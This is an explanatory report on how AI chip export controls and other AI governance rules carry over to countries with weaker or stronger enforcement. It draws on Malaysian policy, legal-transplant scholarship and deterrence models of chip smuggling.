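# Whether AI governance regimes can be carried to countries with weaker or stronger enforcement

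## The basic terms: regimes, chips, computing power and model weights

AI governance is the attempt to steer how people build and use artificial intelligence, through laws, agencies, company policies and agreements between states. A few governments made rules first, and others now copy them or find that a foreign rule depends on their help. A rule that works in one country can fail in another even with the same wording, for example because the second country has porous borders, no power over the companies concerned, or too few officials to catch violators.

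The United States bars the sale of certain advanced AI chips to Chinese companies without a licence. This is an export control, a legal requirement to get permission before sending listed goods, software or technology abroad or giving foreigners access to them. American officials can investigate an American seller, but once a shipment has gone lawfully to a data centre in Malaysia, whether the chips stay there depends partly on Malaysian customs officers and on whoever inspects the building. On 1 December 2026 Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told Parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips," and asked Washington for a list of the buyers, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*.

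### What a regime consists of

A regime is a set of rules together with the bodies, information and sanctions that make people follow them. Scholars of regulation have long used similar definitions. Scott's *Analysing Regulatory Space* (2001) counted as regulation any process that sets norms, monitors the behaviour of those under them, and has some means of keeping that behaviour within limits. *Where risk society meets the regulatory state* (Hood, Rothstein and colleagues, 1999) described regimes as bundles of "director", "detector" and "effector" activities. *Explaining risk regulation regimes* (1999), by the same team, compared how Britain set standards, gathered information and enforced rules for radon in houses, dangerous dogs, pesticide residues and benzene in the air.

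These are all functions. When comparing countries, it helps to list the body that performs them too, because a parliament can copy every function into a statute without assigning anyone to carry it out. A regime then has four parts, which are the rule, the body that applies it, the information that body has, and the sanction. Malaysia's handling of AI chips shows how a country can have some of these parts without the others.

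Start with the rule. Malaysia does not require a licence to import AI chips, but since July 2025 it has required a permit for US chips that leave the country, as The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* reported. The permit covers the exit. It does not cover who uses a chip while it sits in a Malaysian data centre. On 12 November 2026 Johari said he had no plans to investigate a local company that faced allegations of channelling chips to Chinese users. If the company had bought them for its own data centres, he said, "I cannot see what law that we need to use", a remark that *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) records. (Other agencies were still checking the company later that month.)

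The body is the trade ministry, working with customs. Its weak point is a lack of information about who uses the data centres, because Malaysian law has not required them to disclose their end users and most operators have signed confidentiality agreements with their clients. Some operators could not identify the end users even if the ministry asked. A colocation operator supplies the building, power and cooling while its customers bring their own machines, and an analyst quoted in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) said that such operators may know little about who ultimately uses the computing power. The ministry plans to make disclosure compulsory, but only for chips under US export controls.

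The sanction is the penalty the body can impose on a violator, such as a fine, prison or the loss of a licence. US export law adds the denial order, which bars a named person or company from trading in goods under US export controls. The body can impose a sanction only after somebody knows of a violation and can show who committed it. If Malaysia doubled the penalty for exporting a chip without a permit but had no record of who imported the chip, the higher penalty would have little effect.

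Scott's main point was that one body rarely holds all these parts. In Britain, ministers often kept the power to make rules and remove licences, while agencies did the monitoring and courts imposed the fines. Firms usually knew more about their own business than the regulator did, which gave them informal power over how a rule worked in practice. Control of the chip trade is similarly divided. Nvidia, the leading AI chip designer, requires its cloud partners to provide some information about their customers and to limit Chinese business to 49% of the services they offer. So a private American company sets one of the practical limits on data centres in Malaysia, and presumably holds much of the list that the minister wants. A country that copies a statute gets only the rule, and has to find the other three parts itself or depend on someone who has them.

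### Jurisdiction

Jurisdiction is a state's legal power over a person, thing or act. States claim it on several grounds, three of which matter here. A state has jurisdiction over its territory and whatever is in it. It also has jurisdiction over its own citizens and companies, including when they act abroad. Some states, above all the United States, claim jurisdiction over goods of a certain origin, wherever those goods are.

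American export law uses all of these. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, describes the reach of its regulations in *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*. They cover every item in the United States, even one passing through between two other countries, and all goods of US origin "wherever located". They also cover many foreign-made goods that contain controlled American components, generally when those components make up more than 25% of the value, or 10% for the most restricted destinations, and for some goods at any share. Under the foreign-direct-product rules, they cover certain goods with no American parts if the maker used specified American technology or software, or a plant that is itself the product of such technology. Those rules matter a great deal for AI chips, most of which are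 made in Taiwan.

BIS claims narrower authority over persons. It regulates what Americans do anywhere in the world in support of weapons proliferation or certain military-intelligence users, and what anyone, American or foreign, does in breach of a BIS order.

A state can more easily write a law that covers people abroad than enforce it against them. The classic authority is a case from the 1920s, when the French steamer *Lotus* and a Turkish ship, the *Boz-Kourt*, collided on the high seas and eight Turkish sailors and passengers died. Turkey prosecuted the French officer responsible for navigation. France objected that only the state whose flag a ship flies may do that. The Permanent Court of International Justice sided with Turkey in 1927. In its judgment, which WorldCourts reproduces, the court held that a state "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State"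 unless some rule permits it. It also held that states have wide discretion to extend their own laws, and the jurisdiction of their own courts, to persons, property and acts abroad. Lawyers still argue about how wide that discretion is, but the bar on acting in another state's territory is much less controversial. The Turkish penal code of the time was consistent with that bar, since it punished foreigners for certain offences committed abroad against Turkey or its people only if they were arrested in Turkey.

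US law may apply to a chip in Malaysia, but American inspectors cannot enter the data centre without Malaysian consent. The US government can still punish violations from a distance, for example by stopping further supplies, and that deters people who need something from the United States.

### Chips, compute and weights

AI statutes can regulate almost anything, from hiring software to chatbots for children. Controls on the most capable systems tend to apply to the chips, the computing power that chips supply, or the weights of the finished model, each of which crosses borders differently.

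An AI chip is a processor built for the enormous number of parallel calculations needed to train and run a model. Each chip sells for tens of thousands of dollars, and developers of leading models use thousands of them in large data centres that draw a great deal of electricity. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues for governing AI through its hardware because of four properties: large clusters are detectable, owners can exclude others from using them, computing power can be counted, and very few firms make the chips. Chips are also physical goods, so border officers can inspect shipments of them, although smugglers can mislabel the crates.

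Compute is computing power, whether the user owns the chips or rents them. A company in Shanghai can rent chips in Malaysia, send a job to them over the network and get the results back without any goods crossing a border. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes this "remote access" as using the power of chips in another company's data centre without receiving the chips, software or technology behind it. For years BIS advised that its regulations did not cover such a service, because the provider was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts that Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the top chips therefore appeared free to rent time on them in third countries.

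BIS changed its approach in November 2026. Under its new rule, a foreign data centre can need US permission if it begins to supply Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power, even on chips already in place, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). To enforce such a rule, officials need customer records and a way to tell who owns each customer, and checking cargo helps them little. But because the chips never leave the data centre, the operator can cut off a customer the same day if it turns out to be forbidden.

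A model's weights are the numbers it has learned in training. They are stored as a file, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. Training a leading model may occupy thousands of chips for months, but copying its weights takes hours at most. Sastry and colleagues class trained models with data and algorithms as goods that are easy to share and that one person can use without leaving less for others, which makes all three hard to control.

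How enforcement applies to a model depends largely on how the developer distributes the weights. Anyone may download an open-weight model. The export regulations exempt software and technology made available to the public without restriction, including by posting it on the internet, so as written they do not restrict open weights after release. The provider of a hosted model keeps the weights on its own machines and gives users access over a network. Because the provider can see who has an account and close it, a hosted model is more like rented compute than like a file for enforcement purposes.

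BIS once tried to control the file directly. In January 2025 it announced a worldwide licence requirement for the weights of unpublished models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations, as Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) explains. BIS later announced that it would not enforce the framework containing this requirement, and rescinded the framework with the November 2026 rule.

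### From the designer to the data centre

Of chips, computing power and model weights, only chips follow a route that can be traced on a map, usually starting in the United States. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer* names Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon as the four leading American designers. The software that engineers use to lay out the chips is also largely American.

The designers mostly leave manufacturing to a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other firms' designs. For advanced chips, the foundry is nearly always TSMC in Taiwan, which accounts for 90% of output according to MacroPolo's *AI Chips Supply Chain Map*. TSMC depends on ASML in the Netherlands, the only supplier of the machines that print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which holds data and feeds it to the processor quickly. Most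 of this memory comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea. closelooknet's *Who Owns the AI Chip Buildout?* (2026) puts their combined market share at about 88%, but the analysis is unsigned, so the figure is best treated as rough. Advanced packaging, also done mainly in Taiwan, then joins the processor and memory into one unit. Epoch AI estimates that the finished chip ships roughly 16 weeks after the processor leaves fabrication.

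Some of this work has moved to Phoenix, Arizona, where TSMC now produces NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, NVIDIA reports. The chips still go to Taiwan for packaging, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess*.

Server makers then mount the chips on boards and build the boards into racks. The main server makers are Taiwanese, and NVIDIA lists Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron, Pegatron and Inventec among its partners. Several have opened plants in the United States, which still rely heavily on components from Taiwan, China, Malaysia and Vietnam, according to Mexico Business News' *AI Drives Global Shift in Semiconductor Supply Chains*. The finished servers then go to a data centre. A few firms in a few countries carry out the early stages of production, but a data centre can be built almost anywhere with land and enough electricity. By the mid-2020s,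 Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were regularly among the ten largest importers of advanced American AI chips.

Frontier developers are companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability reached at the time. Almost all of them are based in the United States (such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) or China (such as DeepSeek and Alibaba). France, where Mistral is based, is a borderline case. Nearly every other country, including Malaysia, Indonesia, Brazil and Kenya, has none.

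A country without a frontier AI developer can still pass an AI law, perhaps one that closely follows a foreign law, and the US government may ask it to monitor chips that American rules are meant to control. Either way, it takes on a regime developed elsewhere. What must the country have, besides the text of the rule, for that regime to have the same effect there, and can outsiders supply whatever is missing?

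## When a rule that works in one country will work in another

People talk of a law "spreading" abroad in three situations. In the simplest, a country copies the text. Poland received Napoleon's civil code in French, without a translation, according to Graziadei's *Comparative Law as the Study of Transplants and Receptions* (2006). In the second, a government wants to reproduce a law's effect, and the wording hardly matters. If another country keeps factory accidents low by using inspectors, the government might get the same result through insurers who charge dangerous factories more. In the third, a state extends its own rule abroad, as the United States does with its chip controls, and the other country adopts nothing.

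Transfer in the strict sense means adopting a regime that exists elsewhere, and it succeeds only if the regime has the same effect in the new country. A parliament can copy the text quickly, but predicting whether it will have that effect is much harder.

### From "it worked there" to "it will work here"

A minister who wants to borrow a law usually points to its success elsewhere. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright and her co-author Jeremy Hardie took this inference apart in their book *Evidence-Based Policy* (2012). They had in mind social programmes that officials considered proven because a randomised trial had found an effect. As Hardie and Cartwright argued in *Evidence alone is not enough* (2012), a previous success is only part of what a policymaker needs to know. Applied to a law, the inference has three premises:

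1. The rule contributed to the result in the first country.
2. It did so together with certain other conditions.
3. Those conditions, or substitutes for them, exist in the second country.

The conditions in the second premise are support factors. A speed limit slows traffic only if the police can measure speed, identify the driver and impose a fine large enough to deter speeding. These three abilities correspond to the parts of enforcement capacity, which is a state's ability to detect violations, reach the violator and impose a sanction that deters. Other support factors, such as a trade association that expels cheats, have little to do with the state.

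Even the first premise can be uncertain, because accidents may have been falling before the law passed. Random assignment deals with this problem in a trial, but nobody assigns national laws at random, so the evidence for a law usually comes from comparing years or countries.

The other premises get less attention, and the reason shows up in the algebra. Cartwright (2013), in *Evidence, Argument and Prediction*, writes the causal principle behind a trial as

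y(i) = a + b(i)x(i) + z(i)

Here y(i) is the outcome for person or firm i, x(i) is the treatment, a is a constant, and z(i) covers all the other causes that add to the outcome. The term b(i) is the amount that one unit of treatment adds for i, and it depends on i's support factors. In an ideal trial, the measured effect equals the average of b(i) multiplied by the difference in treatment between the two groups. Since b(i) varies from case to case, it is not a fixed property of the treatment, and its average depends on how common the support factors are where the trial took place.

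Suppose a law requires factories to report accidents, and it raises the reporting rate by 40 percentage points among factories that expect an inspection but has no effect on the rest. The law would raise the overall reporting rate by 36 points in a country where 90% of factories expect an inspection, but by only 4 points in a country where 10% do, even though it works by the same mechanism in both.

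One of the book's real examples begins with a randomised trial in Tennessee in the 1980s, which found that pupils learned more in smaller classes. California began to cut class sizes across the whole state in 1996 and needed thousands of extra teachers and classrooms almost at once. Schools hired many teachers who were not fully qualified and took over rooms used for other things, and the results were disappointing. The Tennessee trial was small enough that finding teachers and rooms was not a problem, so its results could not show what would happen when they were scarce.

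Cartwright's own version of the argument also assumes that the rule can play the same causal role in the new country. A fine works on a firm that wants to keep its money. If the treasury covers the firm's losses, the fine may change little, however reliably officials collect it. She argues that supporting this assumption requires a good deal of theory about why the rule works. Identifying the support factors also requires theory, and finding out whether they are present requires local knowledge. Official collections of successful programmes contain neither the theory nor the local knowledge.

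The conclusion can be no more secure than its weakest premise, so excellent evidence that a law worked in Germany does not compensate for a guess about inspectors in Kenya. Successes in many countries may not settle the matter without a theory either. Cartwright accepts that varied evidence helps, but points out that some things generalise better than others. One good measurement of an electron's charge holds for every electron, but the colour of a bird generalises only sometimes, and many causal connections depend on local interactions. Laws are harder still because early adopters tend to resemble each other. Ten successes among rich countries with established regulators may be weak evidence about a country that has just founded its first regulator.

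Regulation also differs from schooling in that some people want it to fail. Cartwright and Stegenga include possible sabotage by a policy's enemies in their list of things to consider before adopting it, and that possibility is central for export controls. Smugglers look for the country where a support factor is missing, so a control can lose much of its effect even if conditions are good in most of the countries it covers.

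A rule can still work where a condition it normally depends on is missing, if something else does the same job. Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard (2001), in *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect*, describe how the limited liability company came to China in the early twentieth century. Many firms used the label but remained unincorporated family businesses. Kinship networks supplied most of their capital and made sure people honoured their obligations, which is part of what company law and courts were supposed to do. Someone who checked only for courts would have wrongly concluded that such businesses could not operate.

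### Watson, Legrand and Kahn-Freund on legal transplants

Comparative lawyers discuss a version of this problem under the name "legal transplants". The legal historian Alan Watson argued in *Legal Transplants* (1974) that borrowing is a main source of legal change and that rules move easily between very different societies.

In nineteenth-century South Australia, the German immigrant Ulrich Hübbe designed a land registration scheme modelled on that of the Hanseatic cities of northern Germany. Sir Robert Torrens campaigned for the scheme, which is now named after him. Graziadei recounts that French colonial governments later introduced versions in Tunisia, Madagascar and Morocco, although most of France registered land in a very different way.

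Legrand (1997), in *The Impossibility of 'Legal Transplants'*, argued that legal rules cannot be transplanted, because a rule consists of both its words and the meaning a particular legal culture gives them, and only the words can be carried to another country. For example, French courts used one article of the French civil code to build a comprehensive system of strict liability (liability without fault) for damage caused by things in someone's custody. Italy and the Netherlands had codes that were largely translations of the French one, but neither developed such a system.

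Watson never claimed that a borrowed rule stays the same. He compared it to a tomato plant that one gardener raises from seed and another plants in different soil, where it may flourish or wither. Legrand, as Watson understood him, would say that the second gardener had not transplanted anything. Much of this dispute is about what counts as the same rule, and a government that wants fewer accidents or fewer smuggled chips does not need to settle that question. But Legrand's point matters in practice, because officials who interpret a borrowed duty in their own way may enforce it sincerely and still get a different result.

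In *On Uses and Misuses of Comparative Law* (Kahn-Freund, 1974), the labour lawyer Otto Kahn-Freund offered lawmakers a continuum for judging whether a law could be moved between countries, with a kidney at one end and a carburettor at the other. A surgeon who transplants a kidney must ask whether the new body will reject it, while a mechanic who moves a carburettor to another car only has to fit it properly. Kahn-Freund placed rules on a shipowner's liability near the carburettor, but thought most laws carried some risk of rejection.

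The size of that risk depends partly on who stands to lose. Britain adopted international rules on bills of lading, the documents that cover goods at sea, but refused to sign the Geneva Conventions of 1930 and 1931 on bills of exchange and cheques. The subject was highly technical, but British lawyers were proud of their own codification of 1882, and the conventions went against their principle that nobody can validate a forgery. Kahn-Freund attributed the refusal to the ideology and power of the legal profession.

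He then argued that climate, religion and the other obstacles Montesquieu had listed in the eighteenth century were mattering less, while the organisation of political power was mattering more. He concluded that rules that allocate power were the hardest to move between countries. His main cautionary example was Britain's Industrial Relations Act 1971, which borrowed from American labour law. Most large unions refused to register under the act, and Parliament repealed it in 1974.

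If Kahn-Freund is right, a common format for recording the serial numbers of AI chips is likely to work well in another country, while a duty to inspect data centres belonging to a minister's business partners is unlikely to, even if its text is shorter and easier to translate. Watson's long list of successful borrowings and Legrand's argument about meaning would help little to distinguish these two rules.

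### A test on 49 countries

Goldbach (2020), in *Why Legal Transplants?*, called for sound experimental and observational studies of how law moves between countries. The best-known statistical attempt is still by Berkowitz and colleagues, published in the European Economic Review in 2003. They suspected that how a country borrowed its law mattered more than which legal family the law came from. An influential line of research had suggested that legal family mattered most, and that English common law protected investors best.

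They classed ten of their 49 countries, including England, France, Germany and the United States, as origins because these had developed their formal legal order largely by themselves. The other 39 had received theirs from abroad, mostly in the nineteenth century. Eleven of these counted as receptive, because they had adapted the foreign law to local conditions or because their people already knew its basic principles. Japan's drafters adapted foreign law by starting with French models, settling mainly on German ones and leaving room for local custom. English settlers in Australia already knew the law they brought with them. The remaining 28 countries, including Colombia, Kenya and Indonesia, counted as unreceptive.

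The outcome was "legality", or how effective legal institutions were between 1980 and 1995. The index combined five scores, each from zero to ten, for the efficiency of the judiciary, the rule of law, the absence of corruption, low risk of expropriation, and low risk of broken contracts. Countries scored between 8.5 and 21.9, with a standard deviation of 4.3.

Other things equal, unreceptive countries scored about 3 points lower on legality than the origin countries, or 70% of a standard deviation. Receptive countries did not differ measurably from the origin countries. Countries with French law scored about 2 points lower, while members of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, scored 4.3 points higher. Legal families alone could not explain the differences between countries. The gap between unreceptive and origin countries remained when the team recoded several countries whose classification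 was doubtful, and when it used other measures of legality from 1997–98.

The finding fits the support-factor argument well, since adaptation and familiarity are both ways of matching a rule to its surroundings. But there are several reasons not to lean on it heavily:

- **Few countries separate the explanations.** Only four of the 28 unreceptive countries belonged to the OECD at the beginning of 1994, and only three of the other 21 did not. The attempt to distinguish the effect of borrowing from whatever OECD membership stands for therefore rests largely on these seven countries.

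- **Legality and income are hard to pull apart.** Their correlation across the sample was 0.906. Good courts may make a country rich, but rich countries can also afford good courts. The paper's estimate that receptive borrowing would have raised Colombia's 1994 income per head from $1,400 to about $3,785 is best read as an illustration of how large the coefficients are.

- **Adaptation may itself be a product of capacity.** Colombia copied a Spanish commercial code almost blindly at a time when its legal profession was underdeveloped. A country with able lawyers is more likely to adapt a foreign code well, and also more likely to run good courts later. The same lawyers could explain both.

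- **The data concern whole legal orders.** A single statute on AI that a country adopts in the 2020s is a much smaller thing than the civil and commercial law it received in the 1860s.

The list of unreceptive countries also includes Singapore, Hong Kong, South Korea and Taiwan, all of which had effective courts and agencies by the end of the twentieth century. So the study provides reasonable evidence that how a country borrows laws matters, much weaker evidence for any particular number, and no evidence that a bad start determines the outcome.

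### How borrowing goes wrong

Political scientists call the same process policy transfer, a term that covers programmes and institutions as well as laws. In *Learning from Abroad* (2000), David Dolowitz and David Marsh distinguished three ways it fails.

In uninformed transfer, the borrower does not know enough about how the policy works in the country it came from. Colombia's commercial code is an example. Its drafters dropped the requirement that the state approve new corporations while such approval was still common in Europe. At the end of the century, Colombia made approval compulsory, after most other countries had relaxed the rule. Berkowitz and colleagues report that the legislative records give no reason for either change.

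A transfer is incomplete when it leaves out something that made the original rule work. In the 1980s Italy reformed its criminal justice system using American law as a model but, as Graziadei notes, did not adopt several crucial aspects of it. Borrowing an AI law without its binding force would also be an incomplete transfer.

In an inappropriate transfer, a country copies a rule without accounting for differences between the two countries, so even a complete and well-understood copy fails. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Russia imported the most sophisticated company law in the region. Shareholders needed working courts to use it, but surveys found Russia's judiciary ineffective, and companies continued to violate shareholders' rights systematically.

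The remedies differ by country. More study would have helped Colombia's drafters, and Italy could have borrowed more of the American system. Russia would have needed either better courts or a law that relied on courts less.

All three failures look like mistakes, but a government may also copy an institution without much interest in whether it works. In *Looking Like a State* (2013), Lant Pritchett, Michael Woolcock and Matt Andrews call this isomorphic mimicry, after harmless snakes that are protected by markings like those of venomous species. Similarly, a government can gain loans, approval or membership of an international body by setting up an agency that looks like a successful foreign one. Outsiders can see a statute and an organisation chart much more easily than whether inspectors visit anyone.

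Lenders and donors have often paid for visible reforms. According to Graziadei, the World Bank spent almost $3 billion on 330 rule-of-law projects from 1990 to the mid-2000s. Goldbach describes how international financial institutions made packages of legal reform a condition of loans. These reforms may still have had real effects. Graziadei thinks there is rarely a plain yes or no answer to whether borrowed laws work as their supporters expect or serve as a façade for other arrangements. One way to find out is to count the inspections, cases and penalties under the law, and to check whether any of the penalties fall on people with political connections.

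### Laws that run ahead of their enforcers

Capacity can grow after a country adopts a law, and sometimes because of it. An agency cannot hire inspectors for a duty that does not exist, and courts learn to handle new types of cases by hearing them. This is a serious objection to waiting until the support factors are in place before passing a law, as the argument so far seems to imply a country should.

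Lawmakers have often borrowed foreign laws to bring about social change. Kahn-Freund distinguished this from borrowing to catch up with a change already under way. His example of a law meant to bring about change was Britain's Race Relations Act 1968, which clearly drew on the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. Requiring Britain to achieve racial equality before adopting the act would have defeated its purpose.

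Turkey is a harder case because whether it counts as a success depends a good deal on the length of time considered. In 1926 it adopted a civil code taken largely from Switzerland, as part of Atatürk's programme to build a secular state. Graziadei writes that most of the population resisted the change, and that official and unofficial law still existed side by side eighty years later. Yet the code lasted, and by then Turkey had amended it to promote equality between men and women in family matters.

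Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews give the main reason for doubt, which is that the pressure to enforce a law may fall if a country gets credit for it as soon as it passes. They also warn of "premature load bearing", in which reformers give a weak organisation more than it can handle. If an agency has ten inspectors for a thousand sites, the inspectors may start inventing reports or taking bribes, and the agency may then be harder to repair than if it had started with fifty sites. Berkowitz and colleagues argue that people don't use a borrowed law they find meaningless, so nobody demands better courts and the courts don't improve. They cautiously suggest borrowing from a country with a similar legal heritage, or else investing substantially in legal information and training before adopting the law.

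Part of the disagreement is about whether the new law gives anyone a reason to push for its enforcement. A law that lets injured workers sue gives them a reason to complain when the courts fail them. Graziadei points out that a country without a consumer movement can copy a consumer protection law that such a movement won elsewhere. Such a law may go unused for a long time. Export controls give people even less reason to push for enforcement, because a country that polices chips on behalf of the United States bears the burden while most of the benefit goes abroad. Pressure to enforce the controls would have to come from outside the country, or from local firms that fear losing their supply.

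Whether a rule will work in another country also depends on how much damage happens before it is properly enforced. If a country passes a law on reporting AI accidents and needs ten years to enforce it properly, it loses ten years of good data, but the later reports are still useful. That loss seems acceptable if the first version of the law is small enough for the agency to handle. Waiting for capacity to grow is a much worse plan for protecting model weights, because a thief who copies the file in the first year will still have it after enforcement improves.

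## Enforcement capacity: what it consists of and how it is measured

Enforcement capacity is a state's ability to detect and punish violations. Its five parts, all of which even an ordinary smuggling case can involve, are legal authority, information, trained staff, the ability to reach the violator, and sanctions that courts will uphold.

In August 2025 American prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals with sending advanced AI chips to China through ALX Solutions, a company in California. According to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, the company was founded 20 days after the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring licences for the chips. Without that requirement, BIS would have had no legal authority over the sales.

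According to the complaint, the company declared the chips as low-technology goods, named freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia as the final users, and took money from firms in China and Hong Kong that were not listed as buyers. It also failed an end-use check in Singapore. BIS makes some of these checks before it grants a licence, to see whether the buyer is genuine, and others after shipment, to see whether the buyer is using the goods properly, according to *Export Controls* (2025) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

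Enforcement agencies need staff who can understand the information they receive. In another case, which prosecutors called Operation Gatekeeper, a network allegedly exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of chips. Workers in American warehouses labeled the chips with a fictitious brand and declared them as "adapters" or "contactor controllers". A customs officer who has never seen an AI server may well let such a shipment through.

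ALX Solutions was in California, where American agents can search offices and question staff. The people who received the chips in China are much harder to reach. Extradition treaties help in some other countries, and a government can pressure a foreign company that has assets in its territory or needs its goods.

The sanction has to survive a challenge in court. In a criminal case, American prosecutors must show that the violator acted wilfully or knowingly, while BIS can impose civil penalties without proving this. If a judge cancels the fine, or it falls on a shell company with no money, the violator loses very little.

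A weakness in detecting violations, reaching violators or winning cases limits what the other two can achieve. Suppose officials notice 30% of violations, can identify and reach the violator half the time, and win 60% of the cases they then bring. The chance that a violation ends in punishment is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 9%. Noticing twice as many violations would raise it to 18%. But if officials could not reach any violators, the chance would be zero however many inspectors the agency hired.

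### Capacity and willingness

A state can have all five parts of enforcement capacity and not use them. Capacity is what officials could do if their government wanted the rule enforced, while willingness is whether the government wants enforcement enough to accept the consequences, which may include angry trading partners and lost investment. A lack of either leads to few cases and few penalties, so outsiders easily mistake one for the other.

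Malaysia's trade minister said that he knew of no law under which to act against a company accused of channelling chips to Chinese users. He may have been describing a real gap in his powers, but a minister who didn't want to disturb a growing data-centre industry could have given the same answer. A lack of capacity can also look like unwillingness. An agency without import records will find few violations, and a foreign government may conclude that the agency is protecting smugglers.

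Looking at what a state does well can help show whether its weak enforcement comes from a lack of capacity or a lack of will. *The Peddling Peril Index (PPI) 2023/2024* (Albright, Burkhard and colleagues, 2024) scores countries on how well they control trade in goods useful for making weapons. Russia scored 188 out of 200 for its legislation and 155 out of 200 for its ability to monitor trade, almost the same as the United States, but −105 out of a possible 400 for enforcement. China scored 197 and 162 on the first two measures and only 58 for enforcement. The index deducts enforcement points for, among other things, government-sanctioned undermining of trade controls, which training more Russian customs officers would not fix.

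Another way is to change the incentives and see how countries respond. In the 2000s the US Commerce Department drafted a regulation to designate "destinations of diversion concern", which would have faced stricter licensing. It targeted countries that had no export control laws and had been transit points for the network of A.Q. Khan, a Pakistani trafficker in nuclear technology. Albright and colleagues report that the department never had to finalise the regulation, because the countries set up control systems. They had evidently been able to pass such laws all along, but passing a law takes little capacity, so the episode is weaker evidence of whether they could enforce one.

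One of the draft criteria for designating a country was "inability or unwillingness" to control diversion. A supplier deciding whether to ship can reasonably treat the two alike, since the goods are diverted either way, but doing so makes less sense when choosing a remedy. Scanners and training are largely wasted on a government that does not want to find diverted goods, while a government that is threatened but has no trained staff may pass a law that nobody can apply.

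The distinction also becomes less clear over time, because governments choose how much capacity to have. A poor country may be unable to afford more inspectors, but if a rich one has too few for decades, the shortage is evidence of its priorities.

BIS's record shows how hard it can be to separate enforcement capacity from willingness, even with good data. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told Congress in July 2026 that its penalties had risen from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, credited the change of administration. Staff numbers cannot explain a twentyfold rise, since the enforcement arm had 247 posts in fiscal 2024 by GAO's count and 299 in fiscal 2026 by Kessler's. But a stronger will to enforce may not explain all of it either. Cadence Design Systems, which makes software for designing chips, accounted for $95 million of the 2025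 total, and investigators often need years to prepare a case of that size. A total that depends heavily on a few settlements can jump without much change in either capacity or willingness.

### How likely punishment has to be

The economist Gary Becker treated crime as a calculation of costs and benefits in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). In a simple version of his argument, a violation brings a gain g if it succeeds. If the authorities catch the violator, which happens with probability p, he loses the gain and pays a penalty F. His expected profit is

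(1 − p)g − pF

This is negative, so that the violation does not pay on average, when

p > g/(g + F)

Suppose a smuggler buys a server full of AI chips for $300,000 and can resell it in China for 28% more. Ignoring his other costs, he gains $84,000. If the penalty is four times the value of the goods, or $1.2 million, the chance of punishment has to exceed 84,000/1,284,000, or about 6.5%, for smuggling to lose money on average. If chips are scarcer in China and the margin is 106%, he gains $318,000 and the chance has to exceed about 21%.

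American law does not currently allow a penalty of four times the value. Peters (2026), who runs export enforcement at BIS, told a House subcommittee in February that the maximum financial penalty was twice the value of the unlawful transaction or about $374,000, whichever was higher (*Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*). The $374,000 figure applies only to shipments worth less than about $187,000. When a congressman asked about tougher penalties, Peters suggested four times the value as a starting point, according to Mangalorean's *US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China's military push*. With a penalty of twice the value, the required chance of punishment rises to about 12% at the lower margin and 35% at the higher one.

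If officers also seize the server, the smuggler loses the $300,000 he paid for it. Adding this loss to the penalty of twice the value lowers the two thresholds to about 8.5% and 26%. The costs of freight, bribes and forged documents reduce his profit, which lowers the thresholds further.

However, F is what the violator actually loses, and for some violators that is far below the legal maximum. In February 2026 BIS announced a $252 million settlement with Applied Materials, a large American maker of chip-making equipment, for illegal exports to a Chinese company. Peters described this as the statutory maximum, which implies sales of about $126 million. Applied Materials can pay such a sum and has much other business to protect, but a front company set up for a few shipments can close instead of paying. As F approaches zero, the required chance of punishment approaches 100%, so fines alone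 will hardly deter the people behind such companies, though prison could if the authorities can arrest them.

The formula also assumes that the smuggler cares only about his average profit. Someone who dislikes risk may stop at a lower chance of punishment. Becker pointed out that for offenders who like risk, raising the chance of punishment by a given percentage deters more than raising the penalty by the same percentage. Both kinds of offender respond to the chance of punishment they believe they face, so an agency that catches many smugglers but never publicises its cases gives up some of the deterrence.

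Enforcement can also raise the gain from smuggling. If officers stop more shipments, chips become scarcer in China and their price rises, so the next smuggler will accept a higher risk. A control can therefore keep many chips out of China even if smuggling stays profitable. That may be enough for a government that mainly wants to limit the total number that get in.

### What a transit country adds

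Many of these shipments pass through another country, where officers can also catch them. For example, if American officials caught 5% of shipments and transit officers caught 10% of the rest, 85.5% would get through (0.95 × 0.90), so the overall detection rate would be 14.5%.

At the 28% margin, American enforcement alone would not deter smuggling even with the higher penalty Peters suggested, because the 5% risk of being caught is below the required 6.5%. Adding enforcement in the transit country would raise the risk well above 6.5%, and slightly above the 12% needed under the existing maximum penalty. At the 106% margin, the combined risk would still be too low. With the higher penalty, it would have to reach 21%, which means the transit country would have to catch about 17% of the shipments that reach it. Under the existing maximum, the transit country would have to catch about 31% of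 them.

These figures assume that the two countries' checks are independent. If both check the same forged certificate and neither calls the buyer, a forgery that fools one will probably fool the other. In the worst case, the transit country would catch every shipment that the Americans could have caught, and the combined chance of detection would be 10%. Sharing information raises the combined chance, because a tip from the exporting country can make the second search much more effective than a random one.

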